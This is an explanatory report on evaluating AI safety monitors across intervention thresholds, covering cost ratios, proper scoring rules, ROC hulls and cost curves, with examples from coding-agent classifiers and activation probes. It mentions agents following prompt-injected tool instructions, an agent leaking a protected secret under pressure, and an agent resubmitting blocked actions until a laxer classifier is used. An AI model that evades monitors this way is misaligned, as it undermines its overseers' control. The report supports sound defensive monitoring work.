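# Comparing AI safety monitors across all intervention thresholds

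## Safety monitors, thresholds and the costs of their errors

An AI safety monitor is a model or program that scores the outputs or actions of another AI system for danger. Companies run monitors on chat assistants, to stop people from getting help with things such as weapons or cyberattacks, and on AI agents, which write code, run commands and handle credentials with little supervision. Whoever deploys the AI system picks a threshold and intervenes when a score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold stops more of the dangerous actions but also interrupts more harmless ones. Deployers differ in how bad they consider an interruption compared with a missed danger, so it is hard to say that one monitor is better than another overall.

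At the largest AI developers, monitors do nearly all of the checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors flag one or two of every thousand agent transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50.

### What a monitor reads and what it returns

Some monitors read text, such as the classifier in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision.

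Other monitors are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the activations, or internal numerical states, of the model they monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe adds very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

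The score can take several forms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, raises an alarm by applying a threshold to the signal from a second model, a verifier. That signal can be the verifier's probability that the text so far is safe or unsafe. A simple probe returns a weighted sum of activations, which can be any real number. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research asked language models to grade whole sessions of coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to the organisation). Some monitors return only yes or no, like the prompted Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues compared with their probes. A yes-or-no monitor has no threshold to adjust, though rewording its prompt can make it stricter or laxer.

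### What follows a flag

In Claude Code's auto mode, a flag blocks one command. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to only one retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

Chat monitors can reroute a request to a different model. When a biology classifier flags a question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company accepted the many false alarms it expected because it believed misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

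Monitors can also flag actions after they have happened. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies watch the agents they use internally. Monitors read transcripts of the agents' completed actions, and human reviewers look at the suspicious ones and decide how to respond. A false alarm here takes up some of a reviewer's time. A correct alarm cannot undo the action, but it may prevent the next one.

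### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

For example, a monitor might review 10,000 actions, 100 of which are dangerous. It flags 80 of the dangerous actions (true positives) and does not flag the other 20 (misses). It also flags 495 of the harmless actions (false alarms) and leaves the remaining 9,405 alone (true negatives).

The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, report the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor fails to flag, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 575, or 14%.

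If the kinds of dangerous and harmless actions stay the same, recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, but precision depends on it heavily. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent pressed a second agent, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret that the second agent's operator had told it to protect. A probe scored each call to the second agent's model just before the model wrote anything. On the test episodes for one model, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. Its precision was 24%, but leaks were unusually common, at 2% of the scored calls, because the experiment was designed to provoke them. With the same recall and false positive rate and one leak in every thousand calls, precision would fall to about 1.5%.

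Two further properties belong to the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the actions that a calibrated monitor scores at 0.3, about 30% turn out to be dangerous. Discrimination is the ability to give dangerous actions higher scores than harmless ones. Halving every score ruins the calibration of a calibrated monitor and leaves its discrimination untouched, since an action at 0.8 still outranks one at 0.3 after they have become 0.4 and 0.15. Which property a deployer needs depends on the job. Apollo Research points out that a ranking is enough for finding the 50 worst sessions in a batch, while a rule that sends every score above 8 to review needs scores that are right in absolute terms. (Apollo measures this against reference severity grades, so it uses "calibration" a little more broadly than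 the definition above.)

At each threshold, a monitor has a false positive rate and a recall, which together make up its operating point. Lowering the threshold traces out the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Suppose a monitor scores two dangerous actions at 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.7, it catches one of the two dangerous actions and flags no harmless ones. At 0.5, it still catches only one dangerous action and also flags one of the three harmless ones. At 0.2, it catches both dangerous actions but flags two of the harmless ones.

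The area under this curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The example has six pairs of one dangerous and one harmless action. The dangerous action scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A monitor that assigned scores at random would average 0.5.

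A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on an agent that had just read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. For each of ten attempts at the same task, the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test was harsh, because an alarm on any safe attempt made the whole case count as a false alarm. The 38 cases also fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Still, the two results are compatible, because AUROC averages over all pairs of dangerous and harmless actions, while performance at a strict threshold depends on how the dangerous actions compare with the few highest-scoring harmless ones.

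### The cost parameter θ

To choose an operating point, a deployer has to specify how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The cost parameter θ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, then θ = 1/(1 + k).

| Statement by a deployer | k | θ |
|---|---|---|
| A miss and a false alarm are equally bad | 1 | 0.5 |
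| A miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 20 | 0.048 |
| One miss is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| A false alarm is 4 times as bad as a miss | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Conversely, k = (1 − θ)/θ, so θ = 0.1 means that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. A deployer with θ near 0 tolerates many interruptions to avoid one miss. If the monitor returns calibrated probabilities, θ is also the threshold with the lowest expected cost, a result that goes back to work on weather warnings. To apply θ = 0.048 to another kind of score, such as severity from 1 to 10, the deployer first needs labelled examples to estimate what share of the actions at each score were dangerous.

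θ compares single errors, and it is easy to confuse with a weight on error rates. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold of each probe by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate for attacks. This looks like the choice of someone who minds a false alarm ten times as much as a miss. But attacks are rare, so one percentage point of false alarms covers far more prompts than one percentage point of misses. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack (a figure chosen here for illustration), the weights would amount to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, or θ ≈ 0.001.

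Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe design they selected for further experiments, the new weights lowered the miss rate on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false positive rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%.

### Why one operating point is not enough

Anthropic published error rates for two versions of the auto mode classifier. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full pipeline, which adds a second stage that reasons about actions flagged by the first, blocked fewer harmless actions (0.4%) but missed more dangerous ones (17%). The miss rates are rough because they rest on only 52 real dangerous actions.

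Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, the fast stage alone would raise about 81,000 more false alarms than the full pipeline and miss 104 fewer dangerous actions, or about 780 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. The fast stage alone is therefore better only if the deployer considers a miss more than 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which means θ below about 0.0013. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the break-even ratio would drop to about 77. Each false alarm here makes the agent retry once. Someone working on a personal project might not accept 780 retries to prevent one deleted branch, but a company whose agents can reach production databases might readily accept that many to avoid a miss.

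The right threshold depends on the intervention as much as on the deployer's temperament. Raghav worked this out for the probe that predicts leaks. If each flag sends one call to review, flagging 5.5% of harmless calls creates a moderate workload. If a flag halts the whole agent, the same threshold would stop 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked anything, because a typical one contains 23 scored calls and any of them can trigger the halt. Raghav's stricter threshold halts about one such episode in twenty, but on the same test data it catches 21% of leaking calls instead of 82%. A published comparison at either threshold would therefore be of little use to a deployer who needed the other.

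The party that builds a monitor often does not bear these costs. In July 2026, Apollo Research gave this as a reason to prefer severity scores to yes-or-no verdicts, since a severity score lets users set the boundary according to their own tolerance for risk instead of leaving it to the monitor's creator. Apollo sells a monitor that works this way. *Announcing Watcher Live* contrasts a bank's security team with someone building a personal website, each of whom can choose the severity at which the product blocks a coding agent's actions. Apollo recommends that nobody block severities 1 to 3 and that everybody block 9 and 10, so customers will differ over the range between. Reading a file of credentials without needing it for the task scores 5, which only a strict customer would block, and overwriting the history of a branch that colleagues are using scores 7.

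A single figure can mislead even when one company both builds the monitor and sets the threshold, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Raising the threshold would also cut fallbacks, but the monitor would miss more dangerous content. Anthropic describes a better classifier, retrained on more careful rules, that still generally fires on dangerous content, but readers can't tell from the 85% alone whether the monitor improved or the old one was made more permissive.

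So a developer who publishes a comparison of monitors, or a company that buys one monitor for many teams, usually has to judge before the deployers have settled on a θ, and sometimes before the deployers know what a flag will do. They need to know whether they can rank two monitors without knowing the cost ratio. This section therefore asks when one monitor's cost is no higher than the other's at every θ, if each deployer picks the best threshold, and what they can still learn from a comparison when neither monitor meets that condition.

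## From weather warnings to elementary scores, 1922–1989

Weather services had to serve users with different costs long before anyone built AI monitors. A road authority and a fruit grower may read the same frost forecast, but they lose very different amounts from needless precautions and unexpected frosts. Meteorologists worked out how each user should act on a probability. Statisticians later showed that the usual scores for probability forecasts are weighted averages of the costs such users would bear.

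### The cost-loss problem

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the simplest version of the problem to Ångström in 1922. A road authority hears the probability of ice overnight and decides whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the authority loses L, which is larger than C.

| | Ice forms | No ice forms |
|---|---|---|
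| Grit | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Suppose ice has probability q. Gritting a road costs C whether or not ice forms, and ice on an untreated road costs L, so doing nothing costs qL on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when C < qL, or q > C/L. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits this rule to Thompson and Brier (1955). If gritting costs $1,000 and ice on an untreated road costs $8,000, the authority should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds 0.125.

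The table charges the authority C even on nights when it was right to grit. Someone with perfect foresight would also have paid C on those nights, so it makes sense to count only the cost above what perfect foresight would have required. A false alarm then costs C, a miss costs L − C, and both correct decisions cost nothing. The two errors together cost L, so the cost parameter is

θ = C / (C + (L − C)) = C/L.

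The threshold in the weather rule is therefore the θ defined in the previous section. Measuring costs relative to perfect foresight subtracts C from the cost of every icy night, whatever the forecast was. Competing forecasters face the same nights, so this does not change any comparison between them. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, make the same point about a bettor and an all-knowing rival.

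Dividing these costs by L gives the elementary score. Let p be a monitor's probability that an action is dangerous, and let y be 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. Then

- S_θ(p, y) = θ if y = 0 and p > θ (a false alarm)
- S_θ(p, y) = 1 − θ if y = 1 and p ≤ θ (a miss)
- S_θ(p, y) = 0 otherwise.

For an AI monitor, C is the cost of intervening and L is the harm a dangerous action does if nobody intervenes. The model assumes that intervening prevents all of that harm and that the deployer cares only about the long-run average. Carter considered an operator with little capital who protects more often than the rule requires, to avoid a run of losses. The average is a reasonable target for a company whose agents occasionally delete a file. It is harder to defend for an accident so large that there would be no later decisions to average over.

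### Murphy's diagrams of expense and value

Costs differ between users, so meteorologists plotted them against C/L. Carter did this for rain forecasts in Boston from April to September 1967. A yes-or-no forecast gives a straight line because it makes the same errors for every user, and only the cost of those errors changes with C/L. Users of a probability forecast can each set their own threshold, so their errors also change with C/L and the line bends. Carter assumed that a yes-or-no forecast announces the more likely outcome, as if every user had C/L = 0.5. In Boston, users who followed the C/L rule had the lowest expense for most values of C/L.

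In 1977 Murphy derived both the expense of several kinds of forecast and measures of their value. He distinguished three diagrams, as Ehm and colleagues describe. The expense diagram shows the average cost of using a forecast at each C/L. The value diagram shows how much the forecast saves compared with knowing only how often the event happens. The relative-value diagram divides this saving by the saving from a perfect forecast.

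A user who knows only the base rate, o, has two sensible policies. Always protecting costs C per occasion, and never protecting costs oL on average. The cheaper of the two is the baseline. With a perfect forecast, the user protects only when the event is coming, so the average cost is oC.

The monitor from the previous section raised 575 flags on 10,000 actions and missed 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. Suppose an intervention costs 5% of the loss it prevents, so C/L = 0.05.

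| Policy | Expense for 10,000 actions, in units of L |
|---|---|
| Flag everything | 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 |
| Flag nothing | 100 |
| Follow the monitor | 575 × 0.05 + 20 = 48.75 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 × 0.05 = 5 |

The baseline is to flag nothing. The monitor's value is 100 − 48.75 = 51.25. Perfect foresight would have a value of 95, so the monitor's relative value is 51.25/95, or 54%.

Richardson writes relative value in terms of the two error rates. With recall H, false positive rate F and α = C/L, it is

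V = [min(α, o) − F(1 − o)α + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα].

This is largest at α = o, where it equals H − F. For the example monitor, the peak is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, at α = 0.01, and the value falls on both sides. Above α = 0.139, which is the monitor's precision (80/575), flagging nothing is better than following the monitor. Only about 14% of flags are correct, so acting on a flag is not worthwhile if its cost is more than 14% of the loss. Below α = 0.0021, flagging everything is better, because 20 of the 9,425 unflagged actions are dangerous and even that risk is enough to justify flagging them. At this threshold, the monitor is therefore useful only to deployers who consider a miss between about 6 and 470 times as bad as a false alarm.

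Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson evaluated five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with C/L near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight, but it gave no benefit to users with C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6. ECMWF also produces probabilities by running its weather model many times from slightly different starting points. When each user chose the best probability threshold, these forecasts were worth more than the yes-or-no forecast to every user, and they helped users across a much wider range of C/L.

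Murphy proved more generally that reliable probabilities ("reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated) are more valuable than either yes-or-no forecasts or the base rate at every C/L. Unreliable probabilities can be less valuable at some ratios, though in Murphy's examples moderately unreliable ones were still more valuable at most or all of them. This is a reason to publish a monitor's probability along with any verdict, and to check its calibration, since a deployer who sets the threshold at C/L is assuming the probability is calibrated.

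### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists also wanted a single grade for each forecaster. Brier (1950) proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. How to grade forecasts had by then been controversial for more than half a century, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness.

Some plausible ways of grading forecasts reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.3, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, |p − y|. Reporting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while reporting 0 gives only 0.3. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming to be certain that it won't rain.

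A scoring rule is proper if honesty is always among the best policies. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, state the condition as follows: if the event has probability q, the expected penalty for reporting q is no higher than for reporting any other p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, (p − y)², is strictly proper. Its expected value is

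q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and only p = q makes the first term zero. The log score, which is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not, is also strictly proper.

The elementary score is proper but not strictly proper. If an action is dangerous with probability q, a report above θ leads to a flag and an expected penalty of θ(1 − q). A report at or below θ leads to no flag and an expected penalty of (1 − θ)q. Flagging has the lower expected penalty when θ(1 − q) < (1 − θ)q, which simplifies to θ < q. An honest report therefore always minimizes the expected penalty. But at θ = 0.1, reports of 0.11 and 0.9 both lead to a flag and get the same penalty, so the score doesn't reward the more accurate one.

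### Every proper score as a weighted average

Averaging elementary scores over many values of θ removes this defect. Let H be a weighting over θ, which can spread its weight smoothly or place a lump of it on a single value. The average is

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_θ(p, y) dH(θ).

Any score of this form is proper. At each θ, the honest report q has an expected penalty no higher than that of any other report p, and this remains true when the penalties are added up with nonnegative weights. Reporting p instead of q changes the decision only for values of θ between p and q, where it raises the expected penalty by |q − θ|. The total increase is therefore the integral of |q − θ| dH(θ) between p and q. If H puts some weight on every interval of θ, every wrong report raises the expected penalty, so the score is strictly proper.

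Conversely, up to technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form once its penalty for a correct forecast made with certainty is set to zero. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace how this result developed. Shuford, Albert and Massengill first described proper scores by an integral in 1966. In 1971, Savage identified the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, the rate at which a forecaster trades a lower penalty under one outcome for a higher penalty under the other. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, recognised this variable as the cost ratio of a yes-or-no decision.

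A sketch of the argument begins with the expected penalty of an honest forecaster, G(q). For a fixed report p, the expected penalty is

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0),

which is a straight line when plotted against q. There is one such line for every possible report. If the score is proper, the lowest line at any q belongs to the honest report, so G runs along the lower edge of all these lines. Such an edge is concave, which means that its slope never increases from left to right. The line for report p touches G at q = p, so it is the tangent there. Its height at q = 0 is S(p, 0), and its height at q = 1 is S(p, 1). The curve G thus determines every penalty.

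Now let h(θ) = −G″(θ) be the rate at which the slope of G falls at θ. Because G is concave, h is never negative. When the report rises slightly from p to p + dp, the tangent tips. Its height at 0 rises by p h(p) dp, and its height at 1 falls by (1 − p) h(p) dp. Adding up these changes, starting from a correct forecast made with certainty, gives

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ θ h(θ) dθ and S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) h(θ) dθ.

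These are averages of elementary scores, weighted by h. If the action is harmless, every deployer with θ below p raises a false alarm and incurs a loss of θ. If it is dangerous, every deployer with θ at or above p misses it and incurs a loss of 1 − θ. Where G has a kink, its slope drops abruptly and H has a point mass at that θ.

Ehm and colleagues give Savage's formula as S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p), where φ is a convex function. Here φ = −G, so the tangents are the same ones turned upside down. Differentiating φ twice gives the weighting.

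Anyone who ranks monitors by a proper score therefore chooses a weighting over θ, knowingly or not. If a monitor's mean elementary score is no higher than a rival's at every θ, the monitor does at least as well as the rival on every proper score. Later work on forecast dominance builds on this result.

### The weightings behind three familiar scores

Take a uniform weighting, h(θ) = 1. The two integrals become

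S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = p²/2 and S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)²/2.

This is half the Brier score. The area under a Murphy curve, which plots the mean elementary score against θ, is therefore half the mean Brier score.

Publications handle the factor of two differently, which causes confusion. Ehm and colleagues use the penalties θ and 1 − θ, as this report does, and get an area of half the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the penalties to 2θ and 2(1 − θ), so their area is the whole Brier score. Flores and colleagues use θ and 1 − θ but equate the uniform average with the whole Brier score, which is twice the correct value. A constant factor never changes which monitor ranks first, but it matters when comparing areas from different publications.

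With the weighting h(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), one factor cancels in each integral:

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − θ) dθ = −log(1 − p) and S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ 1/θ dθ = −log p.

The log score's weight grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. Flores and colleagues point out that the weighting is uniform over the log-odds of θ. The odds of θ are 1/k, where a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, so the log score gives equal weight to the ranges of k from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000.

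Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a single threshold. If all the weight lies at θ = 1/2, each false alarm and each miss scores 1/2, so the mean score is half the error rate and accuracy is 1 minus twice the mean score. Accuracy doesn't measure how well a monitor serves any deployer who minds one kind of error more than the other. The example monitor makes 515 errors in 10,000 actions, so its accuracy is 94.85%, while a monitor that never flags anything makes 100 errors and reaches 99%.

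Accuracy can also hide large differences between probabilities. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compared formulas that combine two probabilities into one. Given 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas produced values from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of them led to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, a deployer would act on 0.86 but not on 0.55.

Accuracy is nevertheless popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while the Brier and log scores were rare.

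### What the weightings imply when misses are rare and costly

The Brier score gives little weight to deployers whose θ is close to 0 because they fear a rare catastrophe. Only 1% of its weight goes to those who consider a miss at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% to those who consider it at least 1,000 times as bad.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two calibrated monitors score the same 10,000 actions, 100 of which are dangerous. The narrow monitor gives 50 of the dangerous actions a probability of 1 and every other action about 0.005. The broad monitor gives 800 actions, including all 100 dangerous ones, a probability of 0.125 and the rest 0.

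| | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.0% | Narrow |
| Mean Brier score | 0.0050 | 0.0088 | Narrow |
| Mean log score | 0.0315 | 0.0301 | Broad |
| Total elementary score at θ = 0.01 | 49.5 | 7.0 | Broad |

At θ = 0.01, the narrow monitor misses 50 dangerous actions. The broad one misses none but raises 700 false alarms, which together are a seventh as bad as those misses for a deployer at this threshold. The broad monitor is better for every deployer who considers a miss more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The Brier score gives those deployers less than 7% of its weight, so the narrow monitor scores much better.

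The log score narrowly favours the broad monitor. It gives far more weight than the Brier score to values of θ near 0, but it gives equal weight to values near 1, where a false alarm is far worse than a miss. Few safety deployers have a θ near 1, so the log score can still understate an improvement that matters only to people concerned mainly with misses.

Users of weather forecasts also tend to have low C/L ratios. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft with fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. For five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain, an event with a base rate of 2%, the users who benefited most obtained about 60% of the value of perfect foresight. The same forecasts had a Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the base rate, of only 0.06. Richardson explains that this score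 equals the overall value of the forecasts to users spread evenly over every C/L from 0 to 1, as Murphy showed in 1966. The score was low because most of those hypothetical users had no use for forecasts of such a rare event.

The choice of weighting can also affect what developers build. In an idealised study, Richardson examined how many runs of the weather model a forecast should combine. Combining more than 30 to 50 runs improved the Brier skill score little. But when the event had a base rate of 1% and users were concentrated at low C/L, adding runs could bring gains up to several hundred runs. By analogy, a team that tunes a monitor on the Brier score could abandon work that would mainly help its most cautious customers.

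Giving heavy weight to extreme ratios also has a drawback. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", a value judgment he found unacceptable. If one monitor gives a dangerous action probability 0.001 and another gives it 0.0001, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.002, while their log scores differ by 2.3. The two probabilities lead to different decisions only for deployers with θ between them, who consider a miss roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Few deployers may be in that range for a monitor that guards against credential theft, but many might be for one that guards against help with biological weapons, and then the difference should be taken seriously despite Selten's objection.

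Selten's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that if a monitor gives probability 0 to an action that turns out to be dangerous, its log score is infinite, and so is its average over any number of other actions. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a case of this among forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than a method from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its mean log score was infinite, against 0.587 for the Dublin method. No single deployer suffers an infinite loss in this model, because an elementary score is never more than 1. The log score can be infinite because it puts unlimited total weight on deployers with θ near 0.

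*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) gave a justification for the log score by showing that it corresponds to the expected returns from bets placed in proportion to the forecast probabilities. A gambler who divides all their money this way and puts nothing on the actual outcome loses everything, so an unlimited penalty makes sense. But a deployer who blocks or allows one action at a time does not risk everything on each decision.

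An evaluator can also choose a different weighting. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a family of scores, introduced by Buja and others in 2005, whose weight is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Setting a = b = 1 gives the Brier weighting, and a = b = 0 gives that of the log score. Unequal values of a and b put more weight on low or high thresholds. With a = 1 and b = 20, for example, half the weight lies below 0.034 and the average θ is about 0.048, the value for a deployer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Under this weighting, the broad monitor in the table does clearly better, with an average loss of 31 per 10,000 actions against 45 for the narrow one.

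Any such weighting also has to reflect how much each deployer would lose from a miss. The elementary score divides costs by L, so a company that would lose $10 million counts the same as a hobbyist who would lose $100, if they have the same θ. To get an average in dollars, the evaluator has to multiply the share of deployers at each θ by their average L. If deployers with low θ tended to have the most to lose, an even spread of deployers across θ would no longer produce the Brier score.

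## ROC curves, cost curves and the dispute over AUROC, 1997–2012

The Brier and log scores can be computed only for monitors that return probabilities, but a ROC curve can also be drawn for a monitor that returns a severity grade or an unscaled number. From the late 1990s, machine-learning researchers used ROC curves to compare classifiers whose future users might weigh false alarms and misses very differently. Many summarized the curve by the area under it, AUROC. In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that AUROC weights errors differently for each classifier, which started a dispute about what it measures.

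### The ROC convex hull

Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett brought ROC analysis to machine learning in 1997. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, they consider a team that must build a fraud detector without knowing exactly what its errors will cost or how common fraud will be. The team can still rule out some classifiers.

Let F be a monitor's false positive rate, R its recall and o the base rate. Its mean elementary score at θ is

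θ(1 − o)F + (1 − θ)o(1 − R).

Two operating points therefore cost the same when the line between them on the ROC plot has slope

m = θ(1 − o) / ((1 − θ)o) = (1 − o)/(k·o),

where a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. Every point on a line with this slope costs the same, and lines closer to the top left corner are cheaper. In Provost and Fawcett's example, harmless cases outnumber fraudulent ones by five to one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/5.

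A deployer can find the operating point with the lowest expected cost by sliding a line of slope m down from the top left corner until it touches a point. Lines of different slopes can touch different points, and these points are the corners of the ROC convex hull. The hull has the shape of a string stretched over all the available points from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A point below the hull is never the first one the line touches, so it never minimises expected cost.

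The two versions of Claude Code's auto mode classifier illustrate this. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the slopes between neighbouring points give the following ranges.

| Policy | False positive rate | Recall | Cheapest when a miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | below 5 |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 83% | 5 to 780 |
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 780 to 14,000 |
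| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | above 14,000 |

Suppose a third classifier had a false positive rate of 4% and a recall of 86%. It would have a lower false positive rate than the fast stage and a higher recall than the full pipeline, so neither would beat it on both measures. But on the line between those two, recall is 87.6% at a false positive rate of 4%. The third classifier lies below that line, so at every cost ratio one of the other two has a lower expected cost.

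Deployers who know their costs only roughly can use a range of slopes. Provost and Fawcett keep the five-to-one ratio for fraud and suppose that a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss $200 to $250. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and one classifier is best across that whole range. When they widen the uncertainty to slopes between 1/2 and 3, three different classifiers are each best in part of the range.

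### Randomizing between two classifiers

The hull also contains the straight segments between its corners, whose points may be unreachable with any single threshold. Provost and Fawcett prove that a deployer can reach any point on a segment by choosing randomly, with the right probabilities, between the classifiers at its two ends for each case. Suppose a company can tolerate false alarms on at most 2% of harmless actions. It could send a random 20% of actions to the fast stage alone and the rest to the full pipeline. Recall would then be about 85.1%, compared with 83% if every action went to the full pipeline.

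Randomizing between two classifiers helps when a deployer has a hard cap on false alarms or can review only a fixed number of cases. Without such a limit, it can't achieve a lower expected cost than the better of the two classifiers, because the expected cost of a mixture is a weighted average of theirs. Randomizing is also a weakness in agent monitoring if the agent is allowed to resubmit blocked actions, since it can keep trying until the more permissive classifier is used.

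### Cost curves

A reader who wants to know which classifier is better at a given cost ratio has to judge slopes on a ROC plot, which is hard to do by eye. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put the operating condition on the horizontal axis instead. Their variable, which they call probability cost, is

x = o(1 − θ) / (o(1 − θ) + (1 − o)θ) = 1/(1 + m).

It runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. The vertical axis gives the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong:

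y = F(1 − x) + (1 − R)x.

Each operating point thus becomes a straight line that starts at the false positive rate on the left and ends at the miss rate on the right. The full pipeline's line rises from 0.004 to 0.17, while the fast stage's falls from 0.085 to 0.066. They cross at x = 0.44, where both have an expected cost of about 7.7% of the maximum. Flagging nothing gives the diagonal that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives the diagonal that falls from 1 to 0.

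The cost curve is the lower envelope of all these lines. At each x, it gives the lowest cost that any of the classifiers achieves, and the best classifier is the one whose line forms the envelope there. Each line on the envelope corresponds to a corner of the ROC convex hull, and each corner of the envelope corresponds to a segment of the hull.

Carter's straight lines for yes-or-no rain forecasts applied to only one base rate, the frequency of rain in Boston. Drummond and Holte's axis combines the cost ratio with the base rate. As a result, one plot covers every base rate, but readers cannot get an absolute cost from it. The break-even ratios worked out earlier for auto mode, 780 and 77, both fall at 0.44 on this axis, where the lines cross.

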